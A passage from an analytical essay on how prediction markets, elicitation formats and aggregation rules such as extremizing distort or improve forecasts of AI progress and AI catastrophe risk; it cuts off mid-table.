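The same opinions can produce any price from 11 to 46 cents, depending on who has the money and how much risk they accept.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard Manski's model as a worst case. When they spread traders' beliefs over a range of ten percentage points, most of their models gave prices within about one percentage point of the average belief. They also compared market prices for American football games with 1.4 million probabilities from contestants, and the prices were close to the contestants' average. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) likewise traces Manski's result to the assumption about risk.

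This is reassuring for football markets, where few people's estimates are more than 20 percentage points from the consensus. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable when beliefs are very dispersed, or when the price is close to zero or a dollar. Both conditions apply to AI catastrophe, for which the two camps in the 2023 project gave median probabilities of 0.12% and 20%.

Weighting traders' beliefs by wealth can be an advantage if traders gain or lose money according to their accuracy. For AI, that process has barely started. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) puts sports betting at roughly 90% of the trading volume on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, so a trader's wealth there could come entirely from sports bets and reflect no accuracy about AI.

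### Do committed traders distort prices?

Election markets attract people who badly want one side to win, so economists have used them to study whether this desire distorts prices. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) analysed a small market on the 1988 US presidential election. The market forecast the result much better than opinion polls did, even though its traders' judgement was substantially biased.

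They argued that the average trader is biased, but marginal traders set the price. If partisans push a contract worth 50 cents up to 55, an unbiased trader can profit by selling to them, and will keep selling until the price falls back. On this view, a market needs enough unbiased traders to correct the price, but the typical trader can be biased.

Unbiased traders can keep a market price close to the true probability only if they hold enough of the money. In the log-utility model, partisans who believe 80% when the truth is 50% would raise the price to 52 cents if they held 7% of the money, and to 65 cents if they held half. Unbiased traders reduce the error in proportion to their wealth but don't eliminate it.

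*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) tested the argument with records of individual trades on Kalshi in the month before the 2024 election. The traders differed sharply from the electorate: 86% were men and half were under 30. A few very active traders supplied most of the money.

| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of volume | Presidential bets favouring Trump | Return |
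|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

Crane and Strumpf used the vote in each trader's home area as a stand-in for the trader's politics. Traders with ten trades or fewer put about five points more of their money on Republican positions when their home area was ten points more Republican. For those with 11 to 100 trades, the difference was three points. Among traders with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, there was no link when the results were weighted by money.

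The prediction market PredictIt limits each trader to $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats placed 36%. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap stops unbiased traders from betting enough to set the price. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, PredictIt had a Brier score of 0.219, which was worse than the uncapped markets (0.166 to 0.185) but better than three poll-based forecasting models (0.241 to 0.252).

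The accuracy scores are weaker evidence than they look because they all concern one event. Trump won, so whoever gave him the highest probability got the best score. Kalshi's price averaged about 57%, the models gave him about 50%, and squaring the errors gives almost exactly the published scores. A market biased towards Trump would have scored just as well. The trading records are better evidence, although the politics of a trader's neighbours are an imperfect guide to the trader's own, and the comparison with PredictIt involves a different election and a different measure of partisanship.

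The marginal-trader argument may not apply to AI, even if it holds for elections. A trader who wants Harris to win but expects Trump to win has a financial incentive to bet on Trump despite that preference. But a trader who is convinced that AGI is two years away expects to profit by betting on early AGI, so the same incentive does not counteract the strong prior. Losses can reduce the prior's influence on the market only after contracts resolve, when the traders who were wrong have less to bet with.

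In Crane and Strumpf's model, the error in the price depends on how unusual the traders are and how much their type affects their beliefs. Either factor can be harmless alone. In election markets, type had almost no effect on the beliefs of the traders who mattered. In AI markets, whatever makes people care enough to trade probably also gives them unusual beliefs.

### When observers share a person's hopes

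Prices can reflect wishful thinking even when traders have no obvious stake in the outcome. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied Manifold, a site where users trade with play money and can open a market on almost anything. In 6,150 markets, users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. Final prices in these markets averaged 49.4%, but 45.0% resolved "yes". The gap was 0.9 points for markets on outside events, such as elections and technology releases.

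The optimism didn't come from the people who set the goals. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%. During the first day, other traders lowered prices on outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered prices on people's own goals by only 0.8 points, not counting markets on outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse. They lowered prices on those unwanted outcomes by 6.4 points, and Chen and colleagues found no overpricing there.

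This looks like wishful thinking on someone else's behalf, but a lack of information could also contribute. A stranger can see the goal but not the person's progress, and may have no suitable base rate. In these markets, the person with the goal accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, often close to the deadline. In markets on outside events, the creators accounted for 9%.

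A market on whether an AI company will meet its own announced target resembles a Manifold market on a personal goal. Traders can read the company's plan, but employees know how the work is going. If the parallel holds, prices will tend to be too high until insiders trade or leak information. The parallel is only suggestive, because companies have track records and Manifold's personal-goal markets are small, with a median of nine traders besides the creator.

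### Why contracts on advanced AI are hard to price

Elections have a date, and the winners can collect their money soon afterwards. Contracts on AGI often have neither advantage.

A long wait for payment lowers the value of a prediction market contract. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth about 61 cents today. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance should therefore pay at most 0.40 × 61, or about 25 cents, for the "yes" side of a ten-year contract. They should pay at most 37 cents for the "no" side, which corresponds to a "yes" price of 63 cents. If the "yes" price is between 25 and 63 cents, they do better by leaving the money in the bank.

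The effect is worse for someone with a strong prior against the event. A trader who is 99% sure that it won't happen within ten years would pay up to 61 cents for a "no" contract, so the "yes" price has to rise above 39 cents before betting on "no" earns more than a savings account. Enthusiasts could hold the "yes" price at 20 cents for years without sceptics betting against them. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* similarly describes long-range political questions as mispriced and thinly traded. Paying interest on traders' deposits would remove much of the problem.

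Thin trading can itself make a market less accurate. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House seats opened six days before the 2024 election and drew only $236,000. Crane and Strumpf report that the contracts scored 0.241, worse than the 0.192 of a model based on polls. Six days is a short test, but the result suggests that using real money isn't enough to make a market accurate.

Extinction is harder for prediction markets to forecast, because nobody would be alive to collect a payout. A contract that pays a dollar if AI kills everyone is worth nothing even to a buyer who is certain that it will happen, so its price should be near zero whatever traders believe.

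The same problem distorts contracts on AGI. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by some date and that half of those cases end in extinction. Extinction then has a 20% chance, and money matters to the trader only in the other 80% of cases. AGI arrives in a quarter of those. Ignoring interest, the trader should therefore pay 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives, despite thinking this is 40% likely. The more dangerous a trader thinks AGI would be, the more their bets will understate how likely they think it is.

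The price a trader will pay also depends on how the event would affect the rest of their wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that it has no such effect, which is implausible for AGI. Suppose a trader with log utility gives AGI a 40% chance and owns so much AI stock that their wealth would triple if it arrived. An extra dollar would then be worth less to them, so they would value the contract at only 18 cents. A programmer with the same belief and utility function, who expected to lose half their wealth if AGI arrived, would value the contract at 57 cents because it would act as insurance. Both values differ from the 40% probability that the traders assign to AGI, even though neither trader is biased.

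Finally, a contract needs a resolution rule that someone can check. The rule for an AGI question might be a list of tests, and developers can train systems to pass those tests before the systems can do most jobs. The price or median forecast may then imply an earlier date than the same people would give for AGI as they understand it. Rules can also delay resolution, as with Metaculus's requirement that a proof of a Millennium Prize problem appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A forecaster who understands AI well can lose money by misreading either kind of rule.

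### Calibration on AI contracts

There is almost no direct evidence on how well calibrated AI contracts are. The largest recent calibration study, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), covers 353 million trades up to the end of 2025 on Kalshi and Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange. It sorts Kalshi's contracts into sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment. It puts 42.5% of Polymarket's markets in a leftover category that includes technology launches, and excludes that category when comparing the two exchanges.

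Le's results for other subjects give some idea of what to expect. Le fits a line relating the log-odds of the outcome to the log-odds of the price. A slope of 1 means prices are about as extreme as they should be, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained. At a slope of 1.32, and with no overall lean towards "yes" or "no", events priced at 20 cents happen about 14% of the time. For political contracts more than a month from closing, the slope was 1.73, so a 20-cent price would mean a probability of about 8%.

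If AI contracts behave similarly, a low price on a distant AI event probably overstates its chance. The cost of tying up money would have the same effect, since it gives sceptics little reason to sell. But the pattern comes from subjects in which thousands of contracts have resolved, and Le's category for the longest time horizons starts at one month. A contract on AGI by 2035 is far outside that range, and the possibility of extinction would lower its price.

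Scoring short-term AI contracts, such as those on benchmark results or release dates, would be a practical start. Analysts would have to include only contracts whose original deadline has passed, because events that happened surprisingly early would otherwise make the market look too sceptical about AI. They would also need data from both slow and fast years of AI progress.

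## Ways of asking that limit the effect of prior beliefs

Researchers can choose how to ask about extinction, and their choice can greatly change the answers, even though no market can pay out on such a forecast in 2100.

### Percentages or odds

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of the public that included a question about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some other events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

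The difference in log-odds equals the combined effect of ten independent pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Few people will ever see that much evidence about extinction.

The percentage format probably pushes answers up, while the "1 in X" format with its list of very rare events probably pushes them down. On a percentage scale, 1% looks small, and anyone who means less has to use decimals. A list that includes very rare events encourages people to choose similarly low odds. The institute changed the format and the comparisons together, so we can't tell which mattered more. A cleaner test would keep "1 in X" but replace lightning with a more common risk, such as the 1-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident.

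Neither median is a good measure of the public's prior. People with a firm view would have given similar answers in both formats, so most respondents probably had no settled probability.

Experts may be less vulnerable to this effect. An institute employee, speaking personally, said that its size had surprised the team, but that it probably mattered less in the 2022 tournament because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but it's a guess. AI researchers' forecasts moved by 69 years when AI Impacts asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks", so expertise doesn't protect people from every effect of wording.

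Reporting medians limits the harm done by a few people who write 0.00001% when they mean 0.001%, as a commenter on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* points out. But in the public survey, the median itself moved. Researchers could learn more by asking about rare events whose frequencies they know, and then using the format that produces the smallest errors.

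### Conditional trees

A forecaster who gives a single probability of human extinction by 2100 may be reporting little more than a general attitude to AI. Splitting the question into parts shows forecasters' reasoning and makes them say in advance what would change their minds.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested one way to limit the effect of prior beliefs. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, usually between 2030 and 2070, and that would greatly change their estimate. The researchers turned these into 75 questions with exact resolution rules.

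Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered a few of the questions.

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much each forecaster would expect to learn from the answer. Let p be the current probability of extinction, and a the probability after learning whether some event happened. The value of that answer is

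D = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

This is how much the forecaster's expected log score improves by moving from p to a, if a is right. The value of the question is the average of D over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. The researchers then divide this value by the value of finding out whether extinction happens, which is the most that anyone starting at p could learn. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

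One of the highest-rated questions is whether AI systems will shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. Freezing assets for over a year would count if it affected at least 1% of a country's population, as would preventing at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance and said that if it happened, their probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. If it didn't, their estimate would fall to about 0.05%. The question removes 25% of this person's uncertainty because half of their probability of extinction (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) depends on that one event.

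The same answer explains most of the question's high rank. The question's average score across the eight superforecasters was 3.6%, but it would be about 0.5% without that answer. None of the differences between the superforecasters' average scores for these questions was statistically significant.

The two groups also disagreed about what some events would mean for the risk of extinction. The table shows how many times higher their estimates of that risk would be, on average, if each event happened.

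| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive, power-seeking AI by 2050 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| High investment in AI but poor signs on safety by 2070 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Part of the difference arises because the superforecasters started at an average of 0.25% and the experts at about 17%, and an estimate of 17% can't become 13 times higher. But the last row shows that the two groups also disagree about what the evidence means. If nobody has built an aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would be more worried and the superforecasters less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters would take the lack of an aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all.

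On average, the questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that could be due to chance. All the ratings in this comparison came from the same small group of sceptical superforecasters, who had also helped to choose the shortlist by giving quick answers. The result is good evidence that popularity is a poor way to choose questions, but it doesn't show that the new questions would also be more informative for people who are worried about AI.

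Weak evidence suggests that the exercise can change a strong prior. Seven of the superforecasters later gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four events, and for extinction under each combination. A spreadsheet showed them the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied. One forecaster's probability rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five forecasters' didn't change. More than six months had passed since the first survey, so news about AI might explain the two increases.

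*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes a more fundamental limit of conditional questions. Because people who disagree often see the world differently, a list of events that one side considers important may leave out whatever the other side's view depends on. Interviewing both sides helps, but only three of the 24 interviewees were sceptical superforecasters, and only one of the experts put the risk below 1%.

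The method also takes a lot of work, since producing the questions required more than 20 interviews. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, each paired with the question about extinction.

### Paying people to predict one another

Scoring forecasts of the early events doesn't reward anyone for being right about extinction itself. Reciprocal scoring is meant to give forecasters a reason to think hard about questions like this instead of repeating their existing views. Organisers recruit people with strong track records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person for getting close to the other group's median.

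Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) why asking forecasters to predict another group's answer could produce honest forecasts. If you expect the other group to research a question carefully, your best guess at their answer is whatever your own careful research suggests, which is also your best guess at the truth.

In the first study, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for accuracy prizes, compete for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or enter a lottery that ignored their forecasts. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, where lower is better.

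| Prize for | Central forecasts | Whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring on central forecasts, and slightly worse when the measure included the high and low ends of people's ranges. Both did better than the lottery. But few people have strong priors about the temperature in Sydney, and on such questions predicting what superforecasters will say is almost the same as predicting the outcome, which may not be true of AI risk.

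The second study was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 possible COVID-19 policies would save. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. The combined median forecast was about 110,000 American deaths in 2021 without a sudden change of policy, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

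A shared prior can make reciprocal scoring fail even if everyone is rational. Karger and colleagues' model avoids this by assuming that every value seems equally likely to people before they see any evidence. Suppose instead that everyone starts at 10% and gives that starting point the same weight as their own research. If your research suggests 30%, you will believe 20%. You will then expect other people's research to suggest about 20%, which would leave them believing about 15%.

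If your prize depends only on matching the other forecasters, your best report is 15%. But they have the same incentive to move their reports towards 10%, which lowers your best report to 12.5%, then 11.25%, and so on. In the end everyone reports 10%, and the research has no effect on the published forecast.

People who also care about the truth won't misreport their beliefs to that extent. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by 15% on average.

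Karger and colleagues discuss a related worry, that forecasters will adjust their answers because they expect others to be biased. They reply that this adjustment no longer helps if the others have strong track records. The reply is reasonable for geopolitics, where superforecasters earned their records, but the two camps disagree about how far those records apply to AI.

People may withhold information that the other group lacks, but if that group is large, someone in it will probably find the information anyway. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But this works only for facts that people can look up, and much of the dispute about AI is over how to interpret facts that both sides already know.

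*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores. The 2022 tournament provided some evidence that people who predicted others' forecasts well were also more accurate on short-range questions. It is unknown whether they are also more accurate on long-range questions.

Drazen Prelec proposed a different method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each respondent gives their own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

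ln(actual share who gave it / typical predicted share),

where the typical share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents earn a second score for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose 30% of a group say that AGI will arrive by 2035, but the typical predictions were 20% "yes" and 80% "no". Those who said "yes" earn ln(30/20), or about 0.41, and those who said "no" earn ln(70/80), or about −0.13.

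This method rewards answers that are more common than people expected, even if they aren't the most popular. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they usually expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common that opinion is. Answering honestly therefore looks like the best way to score. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

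But honesty doesn't improve a poor prior. Someone who sincerely gives AGI a 1% chance, because everyone around them does, has no reason to change that answer. The mathematical argument for honesty also depends on respondents starting from a common prior about the group's opinions, which is doubtful when sceptics and worried experts answer together.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used a similar approach for a question that would otherwise be hard to score. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", a figure the organisers first reported as a probability.

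Critics pointed out that forecasting the panel's verdict differs from forecasting AI progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects the panel as a whole to judge correctly nine times in ten should give an 18% chance that the panel chooses "rapid". That is the sum of a 9% chance that progress is rapid and the panel recognises it (0.1 × 0.9) and a 9% chance that progress isn't rapid but the panel chooses "rapid" by mistake (0.9 × 0.1).

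The same calculation for other beliefs shows that it hides strong priors:

| Belief that progress will be rapid | Forecast that the panel chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 89.2% |

Anyone who read the second column as people's beliefs would think that no one was nearly certain either way.

The critics also pointed out that the question asks for a share of panellists, not a probability. One of them compared it to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a particular volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance has no obvious way to answer.

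Suppose 60% of panellists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 20% would choose it otherwise. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 10% chance expects an average share of 24% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%), but gives only a 10% chance that most panellists will choose "rapid". The best answer is 24% under the squared-error penalty the organisers use, but would be 20% under an absolute-error penalty. Few respondents are likely to work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question.

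The organisers replied that they needed a question they could score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. They also trust the panel's judgement more than any individual's. Even if a panellist will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to ask that person what everyone else will say. The organisers said that several pieces of evidence supported each of their five main findings, and that the criticism did not greatly affect the results. But they accepted that their wording was wrong and corrected it.

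The example of the stubborn panellist is a good argument for using the question to forecast the panel's verdict, but it is also a reason not to use the question to study priors, because the answers leave out the belief a researcher would want to measure. The critics proposed first asking each person for their own probability of rapid progress, then asking for a forecast of the panel's verdict, which the organisers can score. This seems clearly better, and its main drawback is a longer survey.

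A separate complaint was that even the "slow" description included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The critic who raised it gave AI much less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching that level by the end of 2030, while some panellists thought it had already done so. The organisers replied, correctly, that "best match" also covers slower progress, but people with these opposing views could still choose the same option. The options might also have influenced forecasts by suggesting what counts as slow. The organisers said they were testing such framing effects within the panel.

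### When specialists misjudge their colleagues

All these methods work better if people know what their colleagues think. Caviola and Saad tested how well people know this in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 people about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents estimated the chance that such minds would exist by 2040, then predicted the median answer in their own professional group. They earned more if they predicted the median accurately.

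| Group | People | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other sciences | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI specialists underestimated their colleagues' median by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant error. The forecasters overestimated theirs by about 15 points, though there were only seven of them. The groups' medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%, while their average predictions all fell between about 30% and 42%. Respondents apparently knew little about how their profession's views differed from those of others.

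Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the underestimates. Respondents may have thought that they had special insight or that their colleagues were too cautious. People who expect digital minds soon may also keep quiet about it at work, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds unusually early, and respondents may not have allowed for this. In that case, the AI specialists would have understood their profession well and been wrong only about who answered the survey.

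Such errors matter for reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the group's median. An AI specialist who believed 50% but expected a group median of 32% would have a financial reason to report 32%. If everyone did so, the group would appear much more sceptical than it was, and the close agreement between their answers would make the figure look reliable. Caviola and Saad could detect the error because they also asked people for their own beliefs.

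## Ways of combining forecasts from opposed camps

Organisers usually publish a single figure for the forecasts they collect, such as the mean or the median. When forecasters split into camps, as they do on AI risk, the choice of formula can change that figure by more than months of debate changed the individual forecasts.

### What averaging removes

A mean is often more accurate than most of the forecasts behind it, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. The gain depends on how much of the error people share. If n people estimate the same quantity, the expected squared error of their mean is

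b² + v/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

Here b is their average bias, v is the average variance of their errors, and c is the average covariance between two people's errors, which is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction on the same question. Adding people shrinks v/n towards zero, but it leaves b² unchanged and moves the last term towards c.

Suppose everyone's estimates are 10 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points around that level. The expected squared error of the mean is then:

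| Forecasters | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 120 | 160 |
| 100 | 101 | 150.5 |

Averaging forecasts reduces independent errors but not a shared bias. Suppose each forecaster has an expected squared error of 200, half from a shared bias and half from independent errors. Averaging a hundred forecasts would reduce the total to 101, of which 100 comes from the bias. Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all underestimated AI progress, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the underestimate.

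### Five forecasters and four answers

Suppose five forecasters give an AI catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 50%. Here are four ways to combine them, with the log score each would get.

| Rule | Combined forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.8% | −1.78 | −0.18 |
| Median | 2% | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | −2.85 | −0.06 |
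| The same, extremized by a factor of two | 0.4% | −5.58 | −0.004 |

The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds. Its logarithm is the average of the log-odds, which is −2.79 here. Extremizing by a factor of two doubles that to −5.57, which moves the forecast further from 50%. The highest combined forecast is 44 times the lowest, although every method uses the same five forecasts.

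Each rule fits a different explanation of why people disagree, so anyone who picks one is also taking a position on the dispute, perhaps without realising it. The mean is right if one of the five forecasters has the correct model and we have no idea which. The median makes sense if most are roughly right and a few are far off. The geometric mean fits when they all judge the same evidence and their errors are symmetric in log-odds. Extremizing fits when each person holds a different part of the evidence.

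Strong priors affect each way of combining forecasts differently. If one of the forecasters at 1% had said one in a million, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall from 5.8% to 1.0%. A single forecast of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts were. Such extremes don't affect the median, but it depends heavily on who takes part. Replacing one forecaster at 1% with another at 30% would raise it from 2% to 30%. This sensitivity is a serious weakness in a divided group, even though medians were much more accurate than typical individual forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

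A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why do you choose an arithmetic mean for aggregating these estimates?*, recommends averaging log-odds by default, which gives the geometric mean of the odds, partly because log-odds are the natural unit of evidence under Bayes' rule. Suppose all five forecasters see a result that is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming. The geometric mean rises to 19.8% whether we combine the forecasts before or after the update. The ordinary mean gives 44.7% if we combine first and 31.7% if the forecasters update first. This consistency is an advantage, but it doesn't make the geometric mean right when one camp's model is wrong.

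The problem also arises with real forecasts. In the 2023 project, the two camps' final medians were 0.12% and 20%. Their mean is about 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of only 1.7%.

When forecasters fall into two opposed camps, it may be better to publish both camps' estimates than to average them. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe an OECD attempt to measure AI abilities through expert judgement. They think a single estimate is usually most useful for policy, but allow for two or three if there are distinct schools of thought. They also report that computer scientists disagreed about whether existing AI could answer a set of numeracy questions, partly because some pictured a system built for those questions and others pictured a broad ability. Averaging their ratings would have mixed answers to two different questions. In discussion, the computer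 scientists turned out to agree on much of the substance.

### When extremizing helps

Extremizing turns a combined probability p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is the factor, and a value above 1 moves the forecast away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this often improves forecasts. One reason is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster can overshoot by at most one point but can undershoot by many, so the mean ends up too close to 50%. The median avoids this problem.

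The other reason affects medians too. Sensible forecasters know they lack some evidence, so they stay closer to 50% than their own evidence would suggest. But the group has more evidence than any member. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds an independent clue that takes them to 60%. Someone who knew all five clues would be at 88%. If all five had instead reached 60% by reading the same article, 60% would still be the right answer.

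Baron and colleagues tested the idea on the first year of the geopolitical tournament that Atanasov and colleagues later studied. They grouped forecasters by self-rated expertise on each question and looked for the factor that gave the best average Brier score on 80 binary questions.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
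| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert group needed more extremizing, as the theory predicts for people who know they are missing more information. Extremizing gave that group's mean the best score of all. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derives a similar one-parameter formula and applies it to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, accepts that the formula performed well on geopolitical questions but warns that choosing the factor gives analysts an extra degree of freedom.

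That warning applies to the table as well, because Baron and colleagues chose each factor using the same questions on which they scored it. They also left out one question they considered misleading, on which the crowd's mean was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing makes forecasts worse on such questions. In later work they found groups for which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already far too extreme.

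Extremizing, which moves a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, helps to the extent that forecasters hold different information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* presents a model in which the best extremizing factor depends on how much their information overlaps. For AI, the overlap seems large. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The participants in the 2022 and 2023 projects also spent months reading one another's arguments. If people disagree about what shared evidence means, extremizing counts the same evidence several times.

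In the example, extremizing produces a forecast of 0.4%, which is lower than any of the five people's forecasts. It has a better expected log score than the plain geometric mean only if the true chance of catastrophe is below about 2%. If the crowd's forecast is already too low, extremizing makes it worse. Extremizing by a factor of two would have lowered the superforecasters' forecast for the Olympiad result from 2.3% to 0.06%, and their log score from −3.8 to −7.5.

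Extremizing, which moves a combined forecast away from 50%, can push it in the wrong direction even when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose five people start from a base rate of 10%, and each finds an independent clue that doubles the odds. Each now says 18%, and someone with all five clues would say 78%. But extremizing by a factor of two, which squares the odds, lowers the combined forecast from 18% to 4.7%. For an event with a low base rate, the correction should move the forecast away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. Forecasters of AI catastrophe disagree about that base rate, so they would also disagree about whether to raise or lower the combined forecast.

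### The surprisingly popular answer

Averages and medians give a correct minority little influence. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can select a minority's answer. As in the Bayesian truth serum, people answer a question and predict how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

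Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also realise that many others don't. Suppose 60% of people say yes, but 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. People who know both figures, but not which case is real, will predict a share between them. The actual 60% is lower than they predicted, so the rule picks "no".

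Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. On the 290 items for which people also reported their confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

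The results for art are the most relevant to AI. Most artworks are cheap, so someone who doesn't recognise a piece will sensibly guess a low price. A majority vote counts this shared base rate once for every voter. An average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while a majority vote had only a 10% chance. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about 25% of the votes were enough to classify a work as expensive.

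Many of the expert panellists who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem relied on the same base rate, and fifty people citing it provide no more evidence than one. The surprisingly popular rule, which selects the answer that turns out to be more common than respondents predicted, would have favoured the quarter of the panel who gave AI at least a 50% chance of solving one by 2030 if panellists had expected that group to be smaller.

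The rule has a weaker record at predicting future events than at answering factual questions. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared it with majority votes and with FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts. The table gives the share of correct predictions in two of the paper's studies, covering 216 American football games and 110 races in the 2018 US elections.

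| Events | Forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
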